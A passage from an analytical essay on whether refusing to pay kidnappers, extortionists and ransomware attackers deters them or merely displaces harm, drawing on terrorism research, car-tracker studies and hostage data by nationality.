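The hunger strikers wanted changes to a prison regime that only the British government could make. Most manipulators have more choice. If a government refuses a kidnapper, he can ask the hostage's family or employer instead, and if he expects all of them to refuse, he can take somebody else. So even a refusal policy that everyone believes may change who pays or who gets kidnapped without reducing the amount of suffering.

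### How many other responders it takes

Suppose a manipulator can produce suffering once, at a cost of 20, and will end it for a reward of 100. He knows that one responder always refuses, but he can still approach n others, each of whom has a 0.05 probability of yielding. He gets nothing only if all of them refuse, so his chance of success is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Other responders | Chance that at least one yields | Expected reward |
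|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 18.5% | 18.5 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 22.6 |
| 20 | 64.2% | 64.2 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.4 |

If four other responders each refuse 19 times out of 20, the manipulator expects to get back less than he spends, so he produces no suffering. Adding a fifth who refuses just as often makes the suffering worth producing. With 20 others, each has to refuse about 99 times out of 100 before he gives up.

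This assumes that responders decide independently, that asking them costs nothing and that he can sell the relief only once. If each approach costs him 2, he needs eight other responders instead of five. If it costs more than 5, no approach is worthwhile, however many responders there are. If they all yield in the same rare circumstances, for instance only when the hostage is a child, asking more of them helps him little. But the man who runs a group of child beggars collects from everyone who gives, so his takings grow with the number of passers-by.

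A kidnapper also has more options before a capture than after it. He can choose among thousands of families beforehand, but once he holds someone, perhaps three or four parties would pay for that person's release. If he expects a family to refuse, he may choose another victim, whereas an unexpected refusal is more likely to leave a hostage without help.

If other responders take over every case, refusal does not reduce total suffering, and it increases it if finding them causes delay. Even in the earlier 50/20/30 split, where refusal lowered the total from 200 to 190, the reduction disappears if delay raises the suffering in each displaced case from 2 to 2.5.

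### From officials to executives

According to Jenkins, Argentina's urban guerrillas turned from the government to companies in the early 1970s, after the government took a hard line on the first kidnappings. In May 1971 they kidnapped a company's executives and told the company to pay for good works, such as handing out food in poor neighbourhoods, and it complied. In the next case they demanded that the government release prisoners and that a company rehire workers it had dismissed and spend $1 million on shoes and school supplies for poor children. The government refused and searched for the hideout, and the hostage died in the rescue attempt. In 1972 the guerrillas demanded a cash ransom and got it.

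Latin American guerrillas had worried that ransoms would make them look like common criminals, which may be why the Argentines first demanded charity. Ransom demands then rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When foreign companies withdrew their expatriates, the kidnappers took local employees, and the companies were equally obliged to negotiate for them. Argentina had banned private ransoms but rarely interfered with them, so in practice only the state refused to pay.

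Jenkins suggests that government firmness and corporate ransoms "may have created a diversionary instead of a deterrent effect". His caution seems right, because the guerrillas might have targeted companies whatever the government did. One kidnapping could bring in $1 million or more, while the Tupamaros in Uruguay needed about 30 bank robberies to raise that much. Nobody knows how many officials the guerrillas would have kidnapped if the government had paid. But the companies' ransoms financed further operations, so the corporate kidnappings did harm beyond the suffering of the hostages.

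Sandler and Arce cite statistical work by Walter Enders and Todd Sandler that found a switch from hijacking to kidnapping in 1973. Airport metal detectors protected air passengers, but probably put people on the ground at greater risk of being kidnapped. The switch could still have reduced total suffering. If a hijacking holds 100 people for two days and a kidnapping holds one person for 60, replacing one with the other reduces the total time people spend in captivity from 200 days to 60, even though the number of incidents stays the same.

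### Protecting oneself and protecting everyone

When several targets face the same threat, each may protect itself too much or too little. Sandler and Lapan showed this in a 1988 model, separate from their hostage game. Sandler and Arce summarise the model, in which two countries each decide how much to spend on protection and terrorists then attack wherever they expect to gain more. One country's protection can push an attack onto the other. It can also help the other country by protecting that country's visiting citizens, or by making attacks so unrewarding that the terrorists give up.

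An example with invented numbers shows how countries can spend too much on protection. A country loses 100 if it is attacked, and the terrorists choose the less protected of two countries, or toss a coin if both are equally protected. Extra protection costs 10. If neither country buys it, each expects to lose 50. If only one buys it, that country loses 10 and the other loses 100. Each is better off buying it whatever the other does, so both buy it. Each then expects to lose 60, and there are as many attacks as before.

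Now suppose people from both countries are in equal danger wherever an attack happens, and extra protection in either country costs 10 and saves each country 6. A country that pays for the protection gets back only 6, so neither pays, although it would save the two countries 12 in total.

In 2003, Sandler and Arce thought the United States had overprotected its own territory. The country was the target of about 40 percent of transnational terrorist attacks, but apart from those of September 2001, nearly all recent attacks on it had happened abroad, where it had little authority to act. They also point out that sharing intelligence about terrorists can make matters worse if countries don't coordinate their protection, because each may use the information to push attacks onto the others more effectively.

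Refusal has similar effects on other responders. But guards cost money whether or not anyone attacks, whereas refusal does little harm until a manipulator tests it, and then a victim suffers most of the harm. If a responder's refusal only sends manipulators elsewhere, the responder gains at other people's expense and may refuse too readily. It may refuse too rarely if its refusal discourages manipulators in general, because it bears the consequences while others share the benefit. Which of these happens depends largely on whether manipulators can tell which responders will refuse.

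### Car trackers, hidden and advertised

Economists have studied this question using LoJack, a small radio transmitter that lets police find a stolen car. The company hid it in one of many possible places and put no sticker on the car, so thieves in the United States couldn't tell which cars had one. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack was available. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their work, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), reports that every three devices in central cities prevented about one theft a year. A car with LoJack was no less likely to be stolen than a neighbour's, so the owners who installed it received less than 10 percent of the total benefit.

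Car thefts in Boston fell by half after LoJack arrived, though something else may have caused part of the drop. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, which suggests that the drop was not part of a general fall in crime and that car thieves did not turn to other crimes in large numbers. Ayres and Levitt estimated that an additional device in high-crime areas brought society 15 times what it cost, and argued that too few people bought one because buyers received little of this benefit.

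In Mexico, Ford installed LoJack in all new cars of certain models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it, so thieves could avoid the protected cars. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts and found that the risk of theft for protected cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in states without LoJack rose by about 22 a year, so roughly 18 percent of the prevented thefts happened there instead. The increase was concentrated in the nearest states, and Gonzalez-Navarro thinks the trade in stolen parts explains why thieves wanted the same models.

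The 18 percent could be too low. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear increase in thefts of other models in the LoJack states, but the estimate is imprecise. There were almost 4,000 such thefts a year, and the 95 percent margin of error includes an increase of about 165, more than the 119 thefts prevented. An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro 2008), concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those prevented. The later estimate rests on a revised analysis and deserves more weight, but the change shows how much such figures can depend on the analysis used.

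Drivers in Boston who bought a hidden tracker protected their neighbours, while the advertised trackers in Mexico exposed drivers in nearby states to more theft. This fits what one would expect, but the two countries differed in many ways besides the advertising, so the comparison is not a clean experiment.

This only partly conflicts with the earlier finding that manipulators must know about a refusal policy for it to work, because they can know how common refusal is without knowing who refuses. Suppose the 100 manipulators from the earlier illustration, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 100 and a reward of 100, face ten responders, and each can approach only one. If manipulators know how many responders refuse but not which ones, the totals are as follows, with each relieved case again counting as 2 and each unrelieved case as 5.

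| Responders who refuse | Cases produced | Relieved | Unrelieved | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 90 | 81 | 9 | 207 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 175 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 47 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If manipulators can't see who refuses, refusal slightly increases suffering when only a few responders practise it, and reduces it once more than a third do. If manipulators can see who refuses, they all go to the responders who yield, and total suffering stays at 200 until all ten responders refuse, when it falls to zero.

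Hidden refusal thus looks better for a group that can't persuade everybody to join, but it is less humane than a hidden tracker. An owner with a tracker usually gets the car back, and the thief may go to prison, but a kidnapper who unknowingly picks a family that refuses still has the hostage. If captors kill when refused and an unrelieved case counts as 20, hidden refusal by half the responders produces a total of 550, compared with 200 if nobody refuses.

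### How often crime moves

Criminologists have looked for displacement after many kinds of prevention, and they usually find less than people expect. Guerette and Bower (2017), in *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or less rewarding. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the 574 observations in these evaluations. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a systematic review of 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas, also concludes that displacement is uncommon.

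The 26 percent is the share of observations in which researchers saw some displacement, not the share of prevented crimes that moved. If a quarter of observations showed displacement, and half of the prevented crimes moved in each of those, about an eighth of all prevented crimes would have moved, assuming every measure prevented the same number.

Crime may not move elsewhere because many offenders keep to places they know and take opportunities as they arise. A man who steals from unlocked cars on his way home might just walk home if the cars are locked. This is encouraging for refusal policies aimed at casual manipulators, but less so for those aimed at organised ones. A gang that lives off ransoms searches for victims, and can look for another kind when one becomes unprofitable. Researchers also look for displacement mainly in nearby areas, so they would miss a gang that moves to another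 country or takes up another crime.

### Bans on ransomware payments

Criminals who use ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays, can attack a hospital in one country and a manufacturer in another on the same afternoon. A ban on payments that covers only some organisations would therefore test whether partial refusal deters attackers or redirects them to organisations that are still allowed to pay.

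The British government has proposed banning ransomware payments by operators of critical infrastructure and by public bodies, including the National Health Service, councils and schools. It hopes the ban will make these services less attractive targets. After a public consultation that began in January 2025, it confirmed on 22 July that it would go ahead, according to Leiu's *UK government moves to ban ransomware payments for public sector*. Other businesses could still pay but would have to notify the government first, and officials could advise them or warn them that a payment might break the law. Goodwin's *The UK’s Ransomware Strategy* (2026), a law firm's account from February, still describes these measures as proposals and adds a third, the compulsory reporting of attacks.

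Many central government departments already cannot pay ransoms, but Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* calls the hope that a ban will deter attackers "untested". *Will you have to report paying a ransom?*, from the law firm Slaughter and May, warns that private companies outside the ban may become more of a target. This is only a guess, though a reasonable one, and the firm's clients presumably include many such companies.

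The ban makes displacement possible because it covers organisations that attackers can easily identify, such as schools and hospitals. The advertised Ford models in Mexico were similarly easy to identify. Suppose that half of all organisations pay when attacked, that an attack costs 20 and that a ransom is worth 100. If the ban covers a fifth of organisations and attackers choose victims at random, their chance of being paid falls from 50 to 40 percent, still well above the 20 percent they need to break even. The ban would have to cover more than 60 percent of organisations to make random attacks unprofitable. If attackers can choose their victims, they avoid the covered organisations and their chance of being paid stays at 50 percent.

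Some attackers may send malicious emails to everybody and look only afterwards at who has been caught, in which case they will keep hitting hospitals that can't pay. The ban then leaves harm unrelieved, and a hospital without its records may have to cancel operations. The attackers might also lock the systems of a supplier that the ban doesn't cover. Goodwin notes that smaller vendors often serve as a way into larger organisations, and according to Mondaq the government was still working out how the ban should treat supply chains. If a supplier pays to get a hospital's systems running again, the attackers get their money even though the hospital has formally refused.

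Compulsory reporting would at least make the result easier to judge. But interpreting a fall in attacks on public bodies would also require knowing whether attacks on British companies not covered by the policy, and on similar organisations abroad, rose faster than they otherwise would have. British figures would not include attackers who switched to targets in other countries.

### Leaving refusal to others

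Displacement would matter less if every responder refused, but each has a reason to leave refusing to the others. Sandler and Arce illustrate the problem with two countries that could each strike the same terrorist group. A strike benefits both countries by 4 but takes 6 from the country that carries it out. If both strike, each has a net gain of 2. If only one strikes, it has a net loss of 2 while the other gains 4. Each country does better by not striking, whatever the other does, so neither strikes. But if terrorists attack one country much more than the other, a strike might benefit that country by 8. It would then strike alone for a net gain of 2, and the other would still gain 4.

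*Factors of extortion scenarios* also describes resistance to extortion as a public good. Making threats less profitable helps everybody who might receive one, even those who did nothing to resist. Baumann expects the agents most vulnerable to extortion to contribute most, because they benefit most, but extortionists also look for the most vulnerable target. For example, a family that would give anything to get a kidnapped child back would benefit most if nobody paid ransoms, but is least able to help bring that about by refusing to pay.

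The table's example of ten responders shows how strong the temptation to yield can be when refusal is hidden. If all ten yield, each faces ten cases with total suffering of 20. If one begins to refuse, it faces nine cases, all unrelieved, and its total rises to 45, while the total for each of the others falls to 18. A responder that counts only its own cases gains by refusing only if the other nine already refuse. Complete refusal can therefore last once the group achieves it, but a single responder that starts yielding may undo it, because manipulators return and each remaining refuser would then do better to yield as well.

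Advertising removes much of this temptation. If manipulators can see who refuses, the first responder to refuse loses all its cases to the other nine. Each of the others then has a reason to follow, until the last one faces all 100 cases and can end them by refusing too. LoJack sales differed in a similar way between the United States and Mexico. Gonzalez-Navarro observes that too few Americans bought the hidden device, which mostly helped other people, whereas the Mexican scheme put it in more cars but pushed some thefts onto drivers who didn't have it.

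However, a responder can benefit from advertising a policy of refusal that it doesn't keep. A company can announce that it never pays ransoms, become a less likely target, and still pay quietly if someone kidnaps one of its managers. As with the arms sales to Iran, exposure would make genuine refusals less convincing, though here the refusals would be those of other companies.

In one of Baumann's examples, free riding works against the extortionist. Alice's button now destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob, and she makes demands of all ten at once. Paying is less attractive to each person because the others' payments might satisfy her, and because anyone who pays could still lose the $1,000 if somebody else refuses. Baumann is not confident that splitting up in this way would protect people in general, and Alice could avoid the problem by threatening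 them one at a time.

Some responders both fail to refuse and weaken the refusals of others. Sandler and Arce describe governments that let terrorists operate on their territory in return for being left alone. In a 1988 model by Dwight Lee, this arrangement serves a country better than retaliating or doing nothing, and it undermines the efforts of the countries that do retaliate.

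## Kidnapping as a test of refusal policies

For half a century some governments have paid kidnappers and others have refused, so kidnapping is a better test of refusal than most kinds of manufactured suffering. In 2012 David Cohen, the US Treasury official responsible for fighting terrorist finance, suggested that refusal was working. He said that hostage-takers knew which governments paid, and that recent trends appeared to show they preferred not to take Americans or Britons. Researchers who have since examined the data disagree about whether he was right.

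### What happens after a concession

Brandt and colleagues tested Cohen's claim by comparing three groups of countries. The first is the United States and the United Kingdom, which say publicly that they don't pay. The second is the European Union without the United Kingdom. The third is ten countries that reportedly pay: Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Eight of these ten are also EU members, so the second and third groups overlap heavily.

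Jenkins gives the share of cases in which the kidnappers obtained a concession:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| EU without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten paying countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Surprisingly, in the earlier period people who kidnapped Americans obtained concessions more often than people who kidnapped citizens of the ten paying countries, even though the United States had refused concessions since 1973. Jenkins thinks that concessions by other governments and the secret arms sales to Iran may explain this. After 2001, kidnappers of Americans obtained concessions less often than the others, but the gap is narrower than these governments' reputations would suggest. If a concession is worth 100, a kidnapper who went by the later rates would expect 10.7 from taking an American and 23.8 from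 taking a citizen of a paying country. If a kidnapping cost him 20, he would take only the latter, but if it cost him 5, he would take either.

Brandt and colleagues used a Bayesian Poisson change-point model to test whether concessions led to more kidnappings. A Poisson model treats kidnappings as random events with an average monthly rate. If the average is two a month, one month may have none and another five, even though the underlying rate hasn't changed. The methods paper *Game Changers* explains that a change-point model estimates when the underlying pattern shifts. Suppose kidnappers take about two citizens of a group of countries each month until 2006, and about four a month afterwards. The model estimates the date and size of the shift, and because it is Bayesian, it gives a probability for each plausible answer. Researchers can then examine how kidnappings respond to concessions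 with less risk of mistaking a lasting change, such as the arrival of a new armed group, for the effect of a recent ransom.

The researchers estimated that kidnappers' negotiating successes led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013. The 87 percent applies to Americans and Britons, and the two countries are supposed to have avoided that increase by mostly refusing. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), a university press release, instead describes it as the extra kidnappings faced by countries that negotiated compared with countries that did not pay. But Americans were the most frequent victims, and Todd Sandler, one of the researchers, told Horner that they would be "the No. 1 target no matter what we do".

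Sandler also said that a government that gives in to get one hostage back can expect kidnappers to take about one more. Whether this is a bad trade depends on how much worse refusal is for the hostage. Suppose each concession leads to m further kidnappings and the responder concedes every time. One kidnapping then becomes 1 + m + m² + …, or 1/(1 − m), each with suffering h. A refusal causes suffering H once and leads to no more kidnappings. Refusal is therefore better if

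m > 1 − h/H

This is the same as the recognition threshold, which is 60 percent when h is 2 and H is 5, and 90 percent when captors kill and H is 20. If m is 1, as Sandler suggests, the chain of kidnappings never ends and refusal is better in both cases. If m is between 0.64 and 0.87, refusal is better when H is 5 but worse when H is 20. If m is between 0.26 and 0.57, the range for the longer period, conceding is better in both cases. Treating these percentages as extra kidnappings per concession is crude, because they describe a rise in the rate of kidnapping. Still, ransoms can encourage kidnapping without encouraging it enough to justify refusing them.

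The causal claim is also open to doubt. A group that expands into an area with many Europeans will kidnap more of them and collect more ransoms, so kidnappings and ransoms can rise together even if paying ransoms doesn't encourage kidnapping. The model should account for a sudden expansion better than a gradual one. Brandt and colleagues also found that terrorists' deaths generally did not curb kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. It would be a little odd if these kidnappers responded strongly to rewards but hardly at all to the danger of dying.

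### Counting hostages by nationality

If kidnappers prefer citizens of countries that pay ransoms, kidnappings of those citizens should rise faster than kidnappings of other Westerners. Loertscher and Milton (2015) tested this in *Held Hostage* with a database of 1,485 Westerners kidnapped by non-state groups since 2001. Jihadist groups carried out about eight such kidnappings a year from 2001 to 2009 and 17 a year from 2010 to 2014, by which time they might have learned which governments paid. Kidnappings of Turks, Italians and Germans increased roughly in line with the general trend. Kidnappings of French citizens did not discernibly increase, although the press often criticised France for paying.

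In New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman similarly found no clear link between a government's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped. Of the 1,185 Western hostages they counted since 2001, 225 were American, 148 Italian, 143 French and 137 British. Both teams relied on public information and must have counted many of the same people, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent findings would be.

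Kidnappers often don't know whom they are taking. In June 2015 gunmen on motorcycles seized Santiago Lopez Mendez, an Argentine agricultural engineer, in a field in Nigeria. When he tried to explain where he was from, they confused "South America" with "American". In April 2012, after jihadists and Tuareg rebels had begun capturing territory in northern Mali, kidnappers took Beatrice Stockly, a Swiss missionary who had lived in Timbuktu for several years. Loertscher and Milton think that jihadists mostly take whichever Westerners are within reach, which they infer from a few cases and the general trend. The FARC, by contrast, selected its targets carefully.

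Some captors also seem to decide what they want only after they have the hostage. According to *Four Myths About Ransoms*, the Islamic State held 17 hostages in Syria and made no ransom demands for them until at least November 2013, many months after capturing them.

These findings conflict less with those of Brandt and colleagues than they first appear to. Suppose France pays a ransom and the kidnappers, encouraged, seize the next ten Westerners they meet. Kidnappings of French people would rise, and Brandt and colleagues would detect the increase. But kidnappings of Americans and Germans would rise too, so Loertscher and Milton would see no preference for the French. They acknowledge this possibility and say that they did not set out to measure how negotiations affect later kidnappings.

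If kidnappers choose victims this way, American refusal works like a hidden car tracker. It makes Westerners in general slightly less profitable to kidnap, and American hostages suffer much of the harm. The deterrent effect is probably small. Americans and Britons made up about 31 percent of the hostages in New America's count. If their governments always refused and everyone else always paid, someone who kidnapped Westerners at random would still collect a ransom about 69 percent of the time.

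### What refusal costs the hostages

In March 2013 kidnappers in Syria seized two aid workers travelling together, Federico Motka, an Italian, and David Haines, a Briton. The same group held them in the same prison. Motka went free in May 2014, and the Islamic State beheaded Haines four months later. Press accounts noted that the main difference between them was their nationality.

Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47 percent of their American hostages, compared with 12 percent of other Westerners. The groups released 16 percent of the Americans and 24 percent of the Britons, but 50 percent of the Germans, 69 percent of the French and 81 percent of the Italians. Briggs (2022), in *'We do not negotiate with terrorists'*, writes that the Islamic State captured roughly 20 Westerners in Syria in 2013–14 and sent financial demands to all their families, and that every government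 except the American and British ones paid. New America counts 16 continental Europeans among the group's hostages in Syria, of whom 14 went free, while all four Americans died.

The rival explanation is that jihadists hate the United States. They killed their hostages during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the American bombing of the Islamic State, and Jenkins thinks revenge was a major motive. The high American death rate may also partly reflect how many Americans the most murderous group held. By New America's count, the Islamic State and its predecessors murdered 13 of the 15 Americans they held, while al-Qaeda and its affiliates murdered three of eight.

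Hostility is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Loertscher and Milton point out that France has a similar reputation among jihadists, yet jihadists release French hostages far more often. Jenkins notes that jihadists killed 32 percent of their British hostages, while other kidnappers killed only 6 percent of their British hostages. Some of the other kidnappers wanted cash and got it from private parties.

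France may provide a better comparison, because it changed its policy. In 2010, after a failed attempt to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau from al-Qaeda's North African branch, President Nicolas Sarkozy resolved to pay fewer ransoms and try more rescues, though France didn't stop paying altogether. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after that raid, beginning with Germaneau's murder. New America blames the harder policy, but jihadist groups were also taking more Westerners in those years, and four of the other deaths occurred during rescues or in reprisal for attempted or threatened raids.

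Rescues complicate the American figures too. According to PBS, Mellon said that Germany, France, Italy and Spain did not have the military capacity to attempt them, though this fits France poorly. New America found that the hostage died in 20 percent of attempts to free hostages from jihadists. When American forces tried to rescue the American journalist Luke Somers in Yemen in 2014, both he and Pierre Korkie, a South African held with him, died. Somebody had already paid $200,000 for Korkie, who was hours from release.

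A rough calculation combines the highest estimate of deterrence with the death rates. Suppose that 100 Americans are kidnapped under refusal and 47 of them die. If conceding would have led to 87 percent more kidnappings, there would have been 187. At the 12 percent death rate of other Westerners, 22 would have died, so refusal more than doubles the number of deaths. But if hostility would have kept the American death rate at 30 percent even with ransoms, 56 would have died, and refusal saves nine lives. The two policies lead to the same number of deaths if the rate with ransoms is 25 percent. Nobody knows what that rate would have been, and the percentages come from different sets of kidnappings.

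This calculation also leaves out the harm that ransoms fund, which varies greatly between groups. Briggs estimates that European ransoms supplied only 3 to 5 percent of the Islamic State's income in 2013–14. But the security expert Wolfram Lacher, cited in The Africanists' *Kidnapping in the Sahel has become an industry*, says kidnapping for ransom was the most important factor in the growth of al-Qaeda's North African branch in northern Mali.

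### Why the data leave room for both views

Kidnappings of Americans are too rare to reveal a modest effect. The Maryland database records an average of about eight a year, and the yearly total ranges from one to 19. If refusal lowered the average from eight to six, and nothing else changed, it would take about 14 years under each policy for the drop to be twice as large as the usual random variation. Other conditions would probably change over that period, since wars can begin and end in less time.

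Single incidents can also change a country's ranking. One kidnapping in Niger in 2006 accounts for 22 of the 154 Italians in Loertscher and Milton's database. The Islamic State took 77 Turkish consulate workers and truck drivers in 2014, nearly two thirds of the Turks whom jihadists kidnapped over the period. Leaving out such cases makes the trends easier to see, but it could also hide an effect of paying ransoms, because big ransoms may encourage large kidnappings.

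Researchers disagree on how many American victims to count. Horner reports 84 since 2001, Loertscher and Milton report 168, and New America reports 225. The periods differ by a few years, and some of the gap comes from different definitions. Loertscher and Milton include victims of pirates and tribal groups, while Brandt and colleagues studied terrorist kidnappings.

A bigger gap is that the data don't include how many people kidnappers could have taken. If 300,000 Americans and 100,000 French people worked in dangerous places during the period, New America's figures would mean that kidnappers took French people at nearly twice the American rate. If the two groups were the same size, the figures would mean that kidnappers took Americans at more than one and a half times the French rate. Loertscher and Milton say the information needed to settle this is largely unavailable. It would have to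 be local as well as national, because France's colonial history means that more French citizens live and work in parts of Africa where kidnapping is common.

Secret payments make it hard to tell which policy a government actually followed. *Paying Terrorist Ransoms*, a review of 20 countries, found significant differences between what they said in public and what they did in private. Legalbrief's *How kidnappings in the Sahel are changing* (2025) reports that governments in the Sahel case paid financial and political ransoms even when they denied it. The concession rates in the table above also seem too low. According to the table, kidnappers obtained a concession in only 24 percent of cases involving the ten paying countries, yet jihadists released most of their French and Italian hostages. Gilbert and Prather (2024), in the draft paper *No Man Left Behind?*, write that the vast majority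 of kidnapped Americans go free after a ransom or another concession, while the table gives 10.7 percent. Gilbert and Prather include kidnappings by criminals, who are easier to pay off, but this may not explain so large a difference.

Missing payments could bias the results in either direction. If governments hide them at random, some kidnappings that followed a ransom will seem to have followed a refusal, and the effect of ransoms will look too small. If journalists discover payments mainly during waves of kidnapping, when they cover the subject more closely, the effect will look too large. Many kidnappings are missing from the data too, because families and governments often ask the press to keep quiet. Loertscher and Milton found no contemporary reports of the 2008 capture of Jere Van Dyk, an American journalist who first discussed it with the media two years later. *Introducing Transnational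 Terrorist Hostage Event (TTHE) Data Set, 1978 to 2018* (Kim, George and Sandler, 2021) presents a newer collection of 1,974 hostage incidents, but it also relies on media sources.

### Encouraging kidnappers and deterring them

"Paying encourages kidnapping" and "announcing that we won't pay deters it" are different claims, though people often treat them as the same. One can be true and the other false even if kidnappers care only about money. Suppose a kidnapping costs 20 and the ransom is 100, so kidnappers expect a profit if they believe the chance of payment is above 20 percent. A few ransoms that raise the believed chance from 10 to 30 percent make kidnapping profitable, but a refusal policy that lowers it from 90 to 50 percent deters nobody because kidnappers still expect a profit.

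Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing them deters it, though he admits to being "on soft ground". One of his examples is Brazil, where the government freed 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969. Guerrillas then took the Japanese consul general, the German ambassador and the Swiss ambassador in turn. The government gave in each time, and the number of prisoners it freed rose to 40 for the German and 70 for the Swiss. But Uruguay's experience suggests that refusing would not have ended the kidnappings. In 1970 its government refused to free 150 prisoners, and the guerrillas killed their American hostage, Dan Mitrione. In January 1971 they kidnapped the British ambassador. Many of the Uruguayan kidnappings were for publicity and came with no demand.

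Kidnappings had declined in both countries by the mid-1970s, after their governments crushed the groups responsible. The countries' different ransom policies can't explain the decline.

The study by Brandt and colleagues is more direct evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusing them deters it. They measured how kidnappings responded to kidnappers' actual successes, which a government's announcements do not reliably indicate. The official American policy was the same before and after 2001, but the recorded concession rate fell by more than half. At most, the results support refusing concessions in practice. Jenkins calls the results robust but thinks other circumstances need much closer study. He concludes that there is little historical evidence that the American policy has reduced kidnappings, but does not recommend abandoning it for that reason. Refusal also keeps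 money from armed groups, keeps convicted terrorists in prison and stops kidnappers from dictating government policy.

Other evidence on whether concessions encourage further violence is mixed. The Norwegian defence research institute FFI (2004) recorded a relative increase in abductions in Iraq in late July 2004, shortly after the Philippines withdrew its troops to save a hostage. But abductions were part of a wider campaign, and the timing may be a coincidence. START (2012), a review from the University of Maryland, found little systematic evidence that concessions clearly increase or reduce later violence by extremist groups.

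A later study, Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?*, compared attacks by two jihadist groups in West Africa, JNIM and a branch of the Islamic State, between 2017 and 2023. It examined whether attacks by a group that had received a ransom changed more than attacks by the other. It concluded that ransoms led to more or worse attacks in some cases but not in others, though the researchers had difficulty ruling out other sources of funding. These findings concern what groups do with the money, not whether a ransom tempts them to kidnap again.

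Total kidnappings may be too coarse a measure. Liu and Eisner (2024), in *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?*, distinguish between whether an insurgent group kidnaps at all and how often it does so. About a quarter of political armed groups in every region take hostages, according to The Monkey Cage's *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive* (2018). A group that has never kidnapped anyone would first have to find guards and hiding places, so refusal might keep it from starting even if it does little to stop a group that already has them. Comparing hostages' nationalities would not reveal this effect.

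### The Italian and Colombian bans

Italy and Colombia went further than the United States by making it illegal for anyone to pay a ransom. In theory, this stops families and companies from paying when the government won't. Jenkins writes that the bans had little apparent effect, and Briggs says they didn't work. Neither gives figures for kidnappings before and after the bans, so their claims are hard to check.

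Briggs's main objection is that families stopped reporting kidnappings. A family that intends to pay has good reason to avoid the police, and then must deal with the kidnappers without the state's help. Jenkins similarly warns that bans may drive negotiations underground and criminalize people trying to save a relative.

Underreporting also makes a ban look more successful than it is. Suppose kidnappers take 100 people a year and families report 80 of the cases. If the ban deters nobody but lowers reports to 50, the police will record a 38 percent fall in kidnappings. If the police still record 80 cases although families now report only half, the true number has risen to 160. Any claim about the Italian or Colombian ban that relies on police figures therefore needs an independent estimate of how many families did not report.

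A ban also binds a family much less firmly than it seems to. In the earlier hostage example, a penalty above 50 made the government refuse. A family in the same position would refuse only if its expected penalty were above 50, so if the authorities discover and punish only one payment in ten, the penalty itself has to exceed 500. Jenkins expects prosecutors to have difficulty with such cases and thinks many people would find a law that punishes the families morally repugnant. Kidnappers can also foresee these obstacles to enforcement.

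Governments have had similar trouble binding one another. In January 2014 the UN Security Council passed its first resolution devoted to kidnapping for ransom, according to the OSCE's *Kidnap for ransom*. That year, France paid the Islamic State to release hostages. *Closing the Gap*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that key signatories do not support the UN ban in practice.

### When the captor is a government

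These findings can't be applied directly to governments that detain foreigners for leverage, because Brandt and colleagues studied terrorists, and the two databases of Western hostages cover armed groups and pirates. Several of the conditions for refusal change when the captor is a government. A government can check a traveller's passport before arresting her, so it can choose citizens of countries that make concessions. It needs no hideout and runs no risk of arrest, so it can hold people easily. But everyone knows where it is, and the victim's government can threaten it with sanctions. Such a threat could make a weak refusal more effective, as Bob's counterthreat did against Alice.

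The United States hasn't tested refusal with states, because it usually negotiates with them. In July 2022, while Russia was holding the basketball player Brittney Griner, President Biden declared hostage-taking and wrongful detention a national emergency. Russia released her that December in exchange for Viktor Bout, a convicted arms dealer. The exchange helped Griner, but it also showed other governments what they could get for an American celebrity. To tell whether it encouraged later detentions, we would need to estimate how many would have happened anyway.

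Gilbert and Prather's research suggests that the response also depends on who the hostage is. In survey experiments, Americans were less willing to support recovering hostages whose own choices had led to their capture, especially if the ransom or rescue was expensive. Gilbert and Prather also interviewed 22 current and former officials involved in hostage recovery, and found that such judgments influenced internal debates even though official policy treats the circumstances of capture as irrelevant. A government with a list of arriving passengers can exploit this by picking somebody the public will want back, which kidnappers who take whoever is nearby can hardly do.

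## Suffering produced for donors and rescuers

A government that detains a foreigner for leverage eventually makes clear what it wants. People who donate to an orphanage or give to a limping child on the street face no such demand, and may not know that someone manufactured the need.

Far more people also donate to an orphanage than might pay to free a hostage. Suppose an orphanage director receives $50 a year from each of 1,000 donors and spends $20,000 a year running the place. He covers his costs unless more than 600 of them stop giving. Until that many stop, each lost donation leaves less money for food without persuading him to close. The children chose none of this, and unlike a hostage's relatives, donors who refuse probably won't find out what happens to the children.

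Campaigners and scholars have described four practices in which compassion pays for suffering without any explicit threat:

| Practice | Who suffers | Who gains | Who would have to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
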